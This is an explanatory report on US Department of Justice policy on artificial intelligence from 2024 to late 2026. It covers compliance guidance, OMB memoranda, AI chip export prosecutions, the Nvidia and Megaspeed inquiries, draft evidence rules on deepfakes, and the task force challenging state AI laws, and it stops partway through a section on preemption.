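# US Department of Justice policy on artificial intelligence since January 2025

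## The Department's AI programme before 2025 and what became of it

The US Department of Justice (the Department) prosecutes federal crimes and represents the federal government in court. It has more than 115,000 employees and includes the FBI. The Department writes very few rules about artificial intelligence (AI). Its influence comes from deciding whom to charge when someone uses AI to commit a crime, how leniently to treat a company that had sensible controls in place, and which side to take when a state AI law goes to court.

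The Department's policy on AI changed direction in January 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. By the end of 2026 the Department had one task force to challenge state AI laws and another to coordinate enforcement involving AI. It still presents itself as an enforcer of existing law. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' internal controls over "super intelligence", the administration's official name for AI in general since autumn 2026. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the Department does not intend to act as a "general regulator" of the technology.

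### Monaco's programme in 2024

The Department already held under Biden that AI needs no separate body of law. Lisa Monaco, then its second-ranking official, argued this in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*, a speech at the University of Oxford on 14 February 2024. She borrowed a point that Judge Frank Easterbrook had made about the internet in 1996, that it would be a mistake to gather cases about selling horses, racing them or being kicked by them into a "Law of the Horse". "Discrimination using AI is still discrimination", she said, and she said the same of price fixing and identity theft. *Shaping the Department's Artificial Intelligence Efforts*, the Department's list of what Monaco's office did on AI from 2021 to 2025, includes enforcement under the Fair Housing Act and the price-fixing laws, with links to an agreement with Meta and a suit against RealPage over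 its rent-pricing software.

Monaco's new promise was that prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences, where the law let them, for offences that the misuse of AI had made significantly more dangerous. Federal law already punishes crimes more severely when the offender uses a gun, because guns make crimes more dangerous, and she argued that AI can do the same. If the existing sentencing provisions proved too weak, the Department would ask for new ones.

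The obstacle was the US Sentencing Guidelines, which judges consult when setting a sentence. The Guidelines give each offence a base level, which enhancements raise in certain circumstances. The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Announces DOJ's Approach to AI* that no enhancement mentioned AI. A prosecutor would have to argue that using AI amounted to "sophisticated means" or to a special skill that the general public lacks, which would be hard to argue about a chatbot that anyone can use. Cantwell, Ceresney and colleagues, in *DOJ Announces Initiative to Combat AI-Assisted Crime*, were waiting for the Department to explain when prosecutors would ask for the increase and whether it would also seek harsher penalties for companies. The Department said it went on to pursue an enhancement specific to AI.

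Monaco also created AI posts and initiatives inside the Department. In January 2024 it appointed its first Chief AI Officer, Jonathan Mayer, whom Global Relay described as a Princeton assistant professor working on national security, consumer privacy and criminal procedure. Mayer also led a new Emerging Technology Board, set up to advise the Attorney General and Monaco on the Department's own use of AI. At Oxford, Monaco announced Justice AI, six months of meetings with civil society, academia, science, industry and foreign counterparts on topics ranging from civil rights and cybersecurity to corporate compliance and child sexual abuse material. The meetings would inform a report to the president at the end of the year. In the same speech, Monaco put AI at the top of the priorities of the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort with the Commerce Department to enforce export controls.

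### The compliance questions of September 2024

In March 2024 Monaco said in a keynote speech to the American Bar Association that she had directed the Criminal Division to add AI to its guidance on compliance programs, the internal rules, controls and checks that companies use to try to prevent and detect breaches of law. The Division published the updated guidance for prosecutors on 23 September 2024. The law firm Covington, in *DOJ Updates Guidance for Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), listed the expectations on AI among the main changes.

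The three basic questions in the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) are whether a company's program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith and with enough resources, and whether it works in practice. The AI questions come under design, in the part on risk assessment. Prosecutors ask whether the company has a process for spotting risks from new technology, how it judges the effect of AI on its ability to obey criminal law, and whether it handles AI within its ordinary risk management. They ask how it governs the use of AI in the business and in the compliance department, where software might, for example, flag suspicious payments. They also ask what it is doing about unintended consequences and about deliberate or reckless misuse, including by insiders.

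Prosecutors ask more pointed questions about oversight, including whether the company has controls to check that its AI is trustworthy and reliable, and that staff use it lawfully and only for its intended purpose. They also ask, "What baseline of human decision-making is used to assess AI?" This suggests that a company that lets software approve transactions should know how well people did the same job and how the software compares. Prosecutors then ask how the company monitors and enforces accountability for the use of AI, and how it trains its employees. A later passage adds the question of whether the company updates its written policies as new technology brings new risks.

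None of this sets a technical standard or a passing mark, and the Criminal Division calls the questions "neither a checklist nor a formula". A company has to answer them only once prosecutors are investigating it. The answers then help to determine the form of any prosecution or settlement, the size of the penalty, and whether the company must accept an outside monitor. Prosecutors may also give credit to a program that focused on the highest risks, even if it failed to stop the offence. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to prepare their answers early, so questions written for prosecutors also influence firms that nobody is investigating. The Antitrust Division revised its own version in November 2024.

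### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden's order also gave the Attorney General tasks on civil rights and criminal justice (Federal Register, 2023). The Attorney General had to help other agencies enforce existing civil rights law where AI was involved, and have the head of the Civil Rights Division call a meeting of the federal civil rights offices within 90 days. The Department also had to review its capacity to investigate police and other officials who violate people's rights using AI.

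The largest task was a report to the president, due within a year, on AI in the criminal justice system. Under the order, the report was to cover areas including sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance, crime forecasting, prison management and forensic analysis, and to recommend best practices with limits on use. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) is dated 3 December 2024, seven weeks before Biden left office. The Council on Criminal Justice's *DOJ Report on AI in Criminal Justice* groups the contents of the department's report into identification and surveillance, forensic analysis, predictive policing, and risk assessment.

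The Department also had duties under rules for all agencies. On 28 March 2024, on Biden's instructions, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-24-10 on agencies' own use of AI. Each agency needed a Chief AI Officer and, if large, a governance board. Each also had to apply minimum safeguards to uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, and publish an annual inventory of its "use cases", the specific tasks for which it uses or plans to use AI.

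The Department was still building this programme when the administration changed. The Department of Justice's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024), from October of that year, made the Emerging Technology Board the Department's AI governance board, with 20 components represented, from the FBI to the Office of the Pardon Attorney. The Department planned impact assessments similar to its existing privacy reviews, and hoped to finish them for every use affecting rights or safety during 2025. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* for 2024 has 241 entries, an increase of 1,507 per cent, which implies 15 in 2023. Much of the increase probably reflects better counting, since all 42 components answered the request for data. The Department had published its first AI strategy in December 2020, according to Biometric Update's *US Justice developing AI use guidelines for law enforcement,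 civil rights* (2024). FedScoop's *Justice Department OIG calls out lack of an updated public AI strategy* covers the inspector general's complaint that there was still no newer public strategy.

### What the revocation changed in law

Trump revoked Order 14110, Biden's AI order, on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), not through the later Order 14179. The 78 actions revoked by Order 14148 also include Biden's orders on policing and on racial equity, which parts of the Department's AI tasks depended on.

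Revoking an executive order does not by itself undo what officials did under it, so both of Trump's orders set up reviews. Order 14148 required two White House policy directors to examine everything agencies had done under the listed orders. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) gave three presidential advisers the same job for AI. They had to identify any action that conflicted with or obstructed a policy of enhancing American "global AI dominance". The agency concerned would then suspend, revise or rescind it, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". OMB had 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18; no other item had its own deadline.

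The Attorney General's civil rights tasks lapsed on 20 January. Biden's order no longer requires the Department to coordinate with other agencies on discrimination by AI, but the Department may still do so, and the civil rights statutes still apply. The duty to supplement the criminal justice report, where appropriate, also lapsed. The report only made recommendations, and the revocation did not change them. The Council on Criminal Justice continued to call the report "a valuable resource" after the policy changed.

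The Criminal Division bases its compliance questions on the Justice Manual, the Department's internal rulebook, and on the Sentencing Guidelines, so they never depended on Order 14110. Neither January order mentions them. They therefore remained in place after the revocation, although the December 2026 guidance now covers many of the same topics.

Monaco's sentencing policy did not need the order either, because it only concerned how prosecutors used discretion they already had. Neither January order withdrew it, but new leaders can let such a policy lapse by not asking for the longer sentences, and an outsider would have trouble telling. The speech is now in the Department's online archive, under a notice that its contents may be outdated. Justice AI was designed to end after six months of meetings leading up to the year-end report. The Department had meant to follow it with regular meetings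 with outsiders, but that promise was part of its plan for complying with M-24-10, which is no longer in force.

### The Department's own use of AI since 2025

OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, ten days late. In the new memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and adopt AI faster. The tone changed more than the structure did. Every agency still needs a Chief AI Officer, large ones still need a governance board, and nearly all must still publish an inventory each year. Vought could keep these requirements because they were also based on two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, and on an order that Trump had signed in December 2020. The Department's web page for its 2024 inventory cites Order 14110 as the source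 of the duty to publish, while its current page, *Super Intelligence*, cites the Advancing American AI Act.

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10's separate categories for rights and safety with a single category of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they met these and the other minimum practices. After that they had to stop any use that did not comply, unless the Chief AI Officer granted a written waiver. Limited pilots are exempt. Under a footnote important to the Department, the rules cover AI that officials use to carry out an enforcement action, but not AI that they are investigating.

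The Department posted its latest inventory, for 2025, in late January 2026. It has 315 entries, 31 per cent more than the year before, and the Department classed 114 as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. Hansen, in *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*, counted 188 active entries and reported that law enforcement made up about 62 per cent of deployed uses. The FBI went from 19 entries to 50, and the Civil Division, which handles much of the government's civil litigation, went from one to 17.

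Some of these systems directly affect people's liberty. The Bureau of Prisons uses a statistical estimate of how likely new inmates are to misbehave to assign their security level. The US Marshals Service uses face recognition from Clearview AI, a company that has collected billions of images from the internet. The Department gave FedScoop's readers no information beyond its inventory, which describes a Clearview match as an investigative lead that officers must corroborate before they act. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that predictive tools pick up bias from correlated variables even when their makers try to exclude it. He also asked whether defence lawyers will have tools comparable to the software prosecutors use to sift evidence.

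The safeguards were behind schedule. When the inventory came out, about two months before the deadline, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, and Hansen found other components in a similar position, with the work under way. The Department of Justice's *Chief Data Officer Annual Report* (2026), published in April, gives no count of the uses that met the deadline. It confirms that the Department still has a Chief AI Officer, but lists an interim AI policy and an "AI Strategy and Compliance Plan" as unfinished, although M-25-21 had called for strategies and compliance plans by the end of September 2025. The gap that the inspector general had criticised under Biden therefore remained more than a year later.

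How the Department buys AI matters as much as how it governs it, because most of its AI systems are commercial products. In its 2024 compliance plan, the Department acknowledged that it generally had no access to these products' code, models or data. Contracts can give it some control, and Vought's memorandum recommends terms that keep the government's rights in its own data, avoid dependence on one supplier, and stop vendors from training commercial products on agency data without permission. A second memorandum, M-25-22, replaced M-24-18 and gave agencies 180 days to make their purchasing comply. As that deadline approached, Christina Baptista, a senior counsel at the Department, told a conference of the privacy association IAPP that working groups with privacy specialists were reviewing the contract clauses. Baptista welcomed the push for speed, saying that the existing purchasing process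 could not keep up with the technology. Michelle Ramsden, another senior counsel and then still a member of the Emerging Technology Board, said the revision had left more decisions to the agencies.

In July 2025, Trump also ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth seeking" and politically neutral. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, defended this as a fair condition on spending taxpayers' money. Becca Branum and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology replied that agencies cannot apply such a test objectively. Officials were still working out how to measure bias when IAPP reported the exchange.

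## New priorities for corporate crime and AI chip exports from 2025

The Department also changed its criminal priorities on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after Trump revoked Order 14110. Attorney General Pam Bondi issued more than a dozen memoranda within hours of her confirmation, according to the law firm White & Case's *DOJ implements major changes to national security priorities*. Ariail, Stanford and colleagues (2025), in *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*, singled out two that refocused national security work, one on charging, plea bargaining and sentencing and the other on cartels. The Department moved resources towards illegal immigration, cartels and transnational organised crime.

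The charging memo, as quoted by the law firm Saul Ewing, closed the National Security Division's Corporate Enforcement Unit. Two years earlier, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Department had promised the division more than 25 new prosecutors for sanctions evasion, export violations and similar crimes, along with its first chief counsel for corporate enforcement. The closure removed the specialists in corporate cases, but the division's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section and US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district, could still bring them. Nearly all the AI chip cases described below came after the unit closed.

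### The white-collar memo of May 2025

Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, set out the new approach to white-collar crime in a memo of 12 May 2025. It lists ten priority areas, including health care fraud, tariff evasion, fraud on investors, money laundering, bribery that harms US interests, and crimes involving digital assets. AI is not on the list, but prosecutors can still bring an AI case under one of the listed areas. They have to justify it by the harm to investors or public funds, not by the technology.

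On the same day, the division revised its policy on companies that report their own crimes. Prosecutors would now decline to charge a company that came forward voluntarily, cooperated fully, repaired the harm promptly, and had no aggravating circumstances, such as especially serious or repeated misconduct. The earlier version had offered only a presumption that they would decline. The company still had to give up its profits from the offence and compensate victims. A company that narrowly missed these conditions, for example by reporting in good faith but too late to count as voluntary, could expect a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, no outside monitor, and a fine 75 per cent below the bottom of the usual range.

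The policy gave companies a more predictable reward for reporting their own misconduct. It also made the 2024 compliance questions more useful to them, since a company cannot report problems that its controls miss. The policy did not cover export offences, which companies reported to the National Security Division. That division's own policy at the time offered a presumption of a non-prosecution agreement without a fine.

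### An AI fraud case under the new leadership

The Department kept prosecuting people who lied about AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, founder and former chief executive of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. Nate offered to complete a purchase on any shopping website with one tap. Saniger told investors that AI did this without human help, except in unusual cases where the software failed, and raised more than $40 million.

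Prosecutors allege that the true rate of automation was effectively zero. According to the indictment, hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, and Saniger hid this from investors and most of the staff. Prosecutors are treating the case as ordinary investment fraud. They have to show that Saniger knowingly told investors something false that mattered to their decision, but not what counts as AI or how well it should work. The case therefore supports Monaco's claim that existing law was enough for AI crime, even under leaders who dropped much of the rest of her programme.

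### How a chip-export prosecution works

The Department's criminal work involves AI most directly in export cases. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules that these cases enforce, deciding which goods need a licence, for which countries and for which buyers. Since October 2022, BIS has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips, and computers that contain them, to China. The controlled chips include Nvidia's H100 and H200, graphics processing units (GPUs) that companies use to train and run large AI models.

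The main criminal statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Anyone who wilfully breaks the export rules, or conspires to, faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Prosecutors can also charge smuggling, which carries up to ten years.

Wilfulness is usually the hardest element to prove. The government must show that the defendant knew the export was unlawful, but not that he knew which regulation it broke. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving wilfulness, so a careless exporter may be fined rather than imprisoned. Direct evidence of what a defendant knew is rare. Prosecutors instead rely on evidence of concealment, because few people disguise a shipment they believe to be legal.

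Smugglers commonly name a false end user, telling the seller that the chips are for a customer in the United States or in a country to which exports need no licence. Another common method is transshipment, in which they send the chips lawfully to an intermediate country and then on to China. Both methods rely on the seller and US officials seeing mostly paperwork, since a front company may file the same forms as a genuine data centre in Malaysia.

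### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

Monaco launched the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023 to bring Commerce's licensing specialists together with prosecutors and agents from the FBI and Homeland Security. A year later she made AI its top priority. Bondi's February 2025 memoranda disbanded several units, including a task force on foreign influence, but did not list the strike force among those to close.

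It is unclear whether the strike force still operates as a distinct body, though the same agencies still work together. The Department of Justice's announcement of its best-known chip case of 2025, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, credits Commerce agents in Dallas, Homeland Security Investigations, two FBI field offices, prosecutors in Texas and the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section. It does not mention the strike force. The difference probably matters little to smugglers, but the strike force had a public list of priorities against which outsiders could measure its work.

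### The main cases

The first large corporate case of the period concerned chip-design software. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes such software, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Between 2015 and 2021 Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary had supplied the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university that Commerce had put on a restricted list over its supercomputers. Employees in China used another name for the customer. Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties and to serve three years' probation. It received no credit for self-reporting because it had not reported itself. The plea came less than six months after Bondi closed the corporate unit, so the closure did not give companies immunity.

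Operation Gatekeeper, which the Department made public in December 2025, targeted the smuggling of AI chips. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty on 10 October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded the scheme. The Wire China reported that Hsu used Hao Global, a shell company, to buy thousands of the chips from the computer maker Lenovo. According to the local news site Covering Katy, one shipment, described in its paperwork as "Computer Servers", went to Singapore in November 2024 and then to Hong Kong without a licence. Commerce agents stopped another shipment, of 32 chips, in Atlanta in February 2025.

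Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and his sentencing was set for February 2026. The technology company Introl called the case the first conviction for AI diversion.

The allegations against two other defendants show how prosecutors try to prove knowledge of illegality. Fanyue "Tom" Gong, a Chinese citizen who owned a technology company in New York, allegedly had workers in US warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a nonexistent company. The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Chinese IT company, allegedly agreed to tell inspectors not to mention that the goods were going to China, and discussed what story would persuade officials to release a detained shipment. A jury that believes these allegations could easily infer that both men knew the exports were illegal.

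Prosecutors accused Yuan of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act and Gong of conspiring to smuggle goods (Arnold & Porter, 2025). Yuan therefore faces up to 20 years in prison and Gong up to ten, although Gong allegedly ran the relabelling.

Lennart Heim, an independent analyst of AI policy, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but this scheme ran directly through the United States, where law enforcement is much more active. He asked how many more such schemes there were.

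In March 2026 prosecutors brought a case more than fifteen times as large, charging three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) over an alleged plot to send China about $2.5 billion worth of American AI equipment. One of them, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded the company. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Servers with Nvidia's H200 and newer B200 chips allegedly went to a shell buyer in Southeast Asia and on to customers in China, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Surveillance footage allegedly shows two of the men using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, which they put on dummy servers to fool inspectors.

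One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to obstruction of justice and three counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Freifeld (2026) reported the plea from a court filing the next day in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Patel reported that the court had moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, after the defence disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. The subpoena means that a grand jury wants the company's records, but does not in itself make the company a suspect.

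A week before Sun's plea, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley. The Department of Justice announced a three-count indictment over servers worth more than $300 million (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). An FBI official alleged that Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government. The Department said his company shipped the servers without licences in 2023 and 2024 (CNA, *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer*, 2026). The servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026).

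EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) compared five prosecutions and found the same patterns of legitimate-looking companies, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods.

Attorney General Todd Blanche said in December 2026 that the Department had charged 17 defendants with export offences in the past 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *Blanche Says DOJ Has No Evidence Nvidia or Jensen Huang Broke Laws*). This number is a poor guide to the current level of smuggling, because the Lui and Supermicro cases concern schemes that began in 2023, under Biden, and reached court about three years later. A rise in charges in 2026 may reflect old smuggling, better detection, or both.

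### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Prosecutors have so far charged middlemen and people connected with server companies, not the chip designer Nvidia. Nvidia's position became a political issue in late 2026. On 3 December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing its chips "are being smuggled". Senators also questioned him about an affair with Alice Huang, an alleged Chinese agent whose company, Megaspeed, was a large buyer of Nvidia hardware. According to ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 12-6-26* (2026), Jensen Huang testified that the affair lasted from 2024 until early 2026, and it continued after federal investigators had begun looking at Megaspeed and Nvidia had stopped selling to it. *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia 'because of who they are', not crimes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Megaspeed's records show $13.3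 billion in deals for Nvidia hardware.

Trump had already said that the Department had investigated Huang and found him "exonerated". Blanche made a narrower claim in three television interviews on 6 December. ABC News' *Blanche* (2026) reported him saying that the Department had "absolutely" no evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia. He told CBS that this could change, and that "if we learn that anybody at Nvidia has committed a crime", they would face charges, whether or not it was the chief executive. Ma (2026), in *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated' but AG Blanche leaves open*, contrasted this with the president's blanket statement. An exoneration would normally mean that investigators had finished and cleared someone, but Blanche described continuing investigations that had found no evidence so far.

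Blanche was less consistent about whether those investigations include Nvidia. On CBS he said they were into how servers reach China and were not "investigations into Nvidia". On ABC he said the Department did have investigations "going into" Nvidia, because of the other companies it deals with. Both statements may be true if prosecutors are collecting Nvidia's records as evidence against Megaspeed and others. Blanche did say that Nvidia was part of the Megaspeed case but not a target.

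Blanche's explanation on NBC fits the law on wilfulness. He said buyers have to lie to Nvidia to get servers to China, and that they send it false paperwork and "completely fictitious" photographs, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Blanche says Nvidia, Huang, broke no laws in appearances on morning news*. A seller deceived by a customer has not wilfully broken the export rules. The defence would fail if someone at Nvidia knew the truth, and it would weaken if they had deliberately avoided finding out. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, called Huang's testimony "not credible", but prosecutors would need documents or insiders to turn that judgement into a case.

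Blanche also called Nvidia a "good corporate citizen", meaning that it gives the government information when asked and has an export compliance program. The Department's own standard is stricter, since its compliance questions cover whether a program works in practice. Nvidia has not finished checking whether its own program does. It delayed its quarterly results while it examined whether Huang's relationship had led to a violation of US law, and its board reinstated him on 23 November, before the inquiry was complete.

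The Department also depends on Commerce, whose agents investigate many export cases. EconoTimes' *Blanche Denies Justice Department Probe Into Lutnick Over Nvidia Export Controls* (2026) reported allegations that Commerce had delayed investigations into suspected illegal chip sales. Blanche said the Department was not investigating Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. If the allegations are true, the number of prosecutions partly reflects which cases Commerce chose to pursue.

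### Prosecuting smugglers while licensing sales

Operation Gatekeeper became public within a day of Trump's announcement that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the two chips in the case, to approved customers in China. CyberScoop noted that Trump was preparing to loosen export restrictions even as the Department prosecuted people who evaded them.

Legally, there is no contradiction, because a licensing system permits some sales and forbids others, and Hsu had no licence. A later relaxation of the rules does not excuse an earlier export, because a court considers what the rules required and what the defendant knew at the time.

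In sworn statements, Commerce investigators described the H100 and H200 as among the most sensitive technologies under US export control. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in the case, said, "The country that controls these chips will control AI technology". If that is why smuggling H200s is serious, a licensed H200 in a Chinese data centre should also be a concern. A defence lawyer can argue this at sentencing, where the harm done by an offence matters more than it does at trial.

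The administration replied that licensed sales keep the government in control. Trump said that the chips would go only to approved customers, under conditions that protected national security, and that the United States would take 25 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had argued more generally that keeping American chips out of foreign markets would hand those markets to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival.

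In January 2026 Commerce put the decision into a rule that replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Applicants had to show, among other things, that the sales would not cause US shortages, that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips, and that the buyer had adequate security procedures. Total shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what the company sold to American customers.

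The reply is convincing for the B200, a Blackwell chip that features in the Supermicro case and that the January rule did not open to China. It is weaker for the H200. A licence gives officials a named buyer, a cap on volume and a share of the money, none of which they get from a smuggler. But they still have to trust what the buyer tells them about who will use the chips, and most of these prosecutions are about false statements of that kind.

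Commerce has since tightened the rules on transit routes. By 1 December 2026 it had said that shipments of advanced chips to five more countries would need licences, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, EconoTimes reported. This could make prosecutions simpler. Sending chips to an intermediate country without a required licence is an offence if the exporter knew that it was unlawful, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the exporter knew the chips would continue to China, as they do when the first shipment needs no licence.

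## The AI Action Plan and the lawsuits over state AI laws

The *2025 AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, contains dozens of recommended actions. The Department leads only two of them, and both concern deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video and audio made with AI.

Under the AI Action Plan, the Department should issue guidance asking agencies that hold hearings, for example over disability benefits, to explore a standard for suspected deepfakes similar to a draft court rule, Rule 901(c). The Department's Office of Legal Policy should also comment formally on any deepfake proposal for the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern what evidence federal courts admit.

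Commerce leads enforcement of chip export controls. It is to work with intelligence agencies to find out where smugglers divert chips, and with White House offices to explore ways to verify chips' locations. The Plan gives the Justice Department no part in this, although Justice Department prosecutors bring the criminal cases. OMB leads an effort to limit AI-related funding for states with burdensome AI laws, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is to check whether state AI rules obstruct its work. The Plan also says the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws", and it does not propose suing any state.

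### Draft court rules on AI evidence

In federal court, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what the party claims. Testimony from a witness who recognises the voice is often enough. Rule 901(c) would set a stricter standard for some alleged deepfakes. The party alleging a deepfake would first have to produce evidence from which a reasonable person could find that someone had fabricated the item with generative AI. If they did, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

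Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explained why the committee he chairs is holding this draft in reserve. Only 15 of the 931 federal trial judges who responded to a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge, but rule-making is slow, so the committee wants a text ready in case the problem grows. The draft would already change some results. A federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge, whereas under the draft the judge would have had to decide whether the video was probably real.

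In May 2026 the Department's representative on the committee, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the other members that Rule 901(c) was not ready for publication and that the existing rules were adequate, since courts had handled doctored photographs for years. She also predicted that because judges are reluctant to make criminal defendants reveal their trial strategy, they would routinely excuse defendants from giving advance notice of a deepfake claim. Another member imagined a defendant surprising prosecutors at trial with a fake video of a cooperating witness. The committee's reporter, who drafts its rules, suggested that Rule 901(c) would protect prosecutors better there than current law does.

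Shapiro's position is hard to reconcile with the Plan, under which the Department should encourage other agencies to consider a similar standard. One could defend both, because agency hearings generally follow looser rules of evidence than courts. It is unclear whether the Department has issued the guidance. The committee has never published Rule 901(c) for public comment, so the Office of Legal Policy has had no formal comment period in which to respond.

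Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a face recognition match. Expert witnesses have to show that their methods are reliable, but a party can try to avoid that test by presenting the software's output through a technician who ran the software but doesn't know how it works. Rule 707 would apply the same test to the output itself. Under the version the committee revised in May 2026, the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system, and would have to notify the other side.

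The Department opposed Rule 707 and in 2025 cast the only vote against releasing the first version for public comment. It later sent the committee a letter that Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* ranked among the most noteworthy responses. Prosecutors have more at stake than most litigants. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026, the committee decided to consult technology specialists on both drafts before proceeding. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that Rule 707 would take effect in more than three years at the earliest.

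### Executive Order 14365 and the AI Litigation Task Force

On 11 December 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued in the order that 50 different sets of state rules were hard on start-ups and that some states were forcing "ideological bias" into AI models. He gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI".

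Other agencies had to support this effort. Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of onerous state laws, and states on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which it enforces, overrides state laws requiring AI models to alter truthful outputs. The FCC had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce missed its March 2026 deadline and had still not released the list in late April.

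Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026, a day before her deadline. Under her memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the Attorney General or a designee chairs the task force, and the Associate Attorney General, the Justice Department's third-ranking official, is vice chair. The other members come from the offices of the Deputy and Associate Attorneys General, the Civil Division, and the Office of the Solicitor General, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court. The task force consults White House advisers about which laws to challenge.

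Challenging state AI laws is the task force's "sole responsibility", so it does not prosecute crimes that involve AI. The phrase does not bar other parts of the Department from opposing a state law. The Department announced a separate task force on AI enforcement in November 2026, as Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

The order contains exceptions for child safety, for data centres and computing infrastructure, and for states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the bill that White House advisers were to draft for Congress. The section on the task force does not protect such laws from lawsuits, so the Department can still go to court to oppose a state AI law meant to protect children, as it did with Minnesota's in August 2026.

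### The arguments over preemption, commerce and speech

An executive order can direct the Department to sue, but it cannot override a state law by itself. Preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, must rest on the Constitution, a treaty, a statute, or a regulation that an agency issued under powers Congress gave it. To prove preemption, the Department would have to identify a particular federal law and show that Congress meant to exclude state rules, that a company could not obey both laws, or that the state law frustrated the federal law's purpose.

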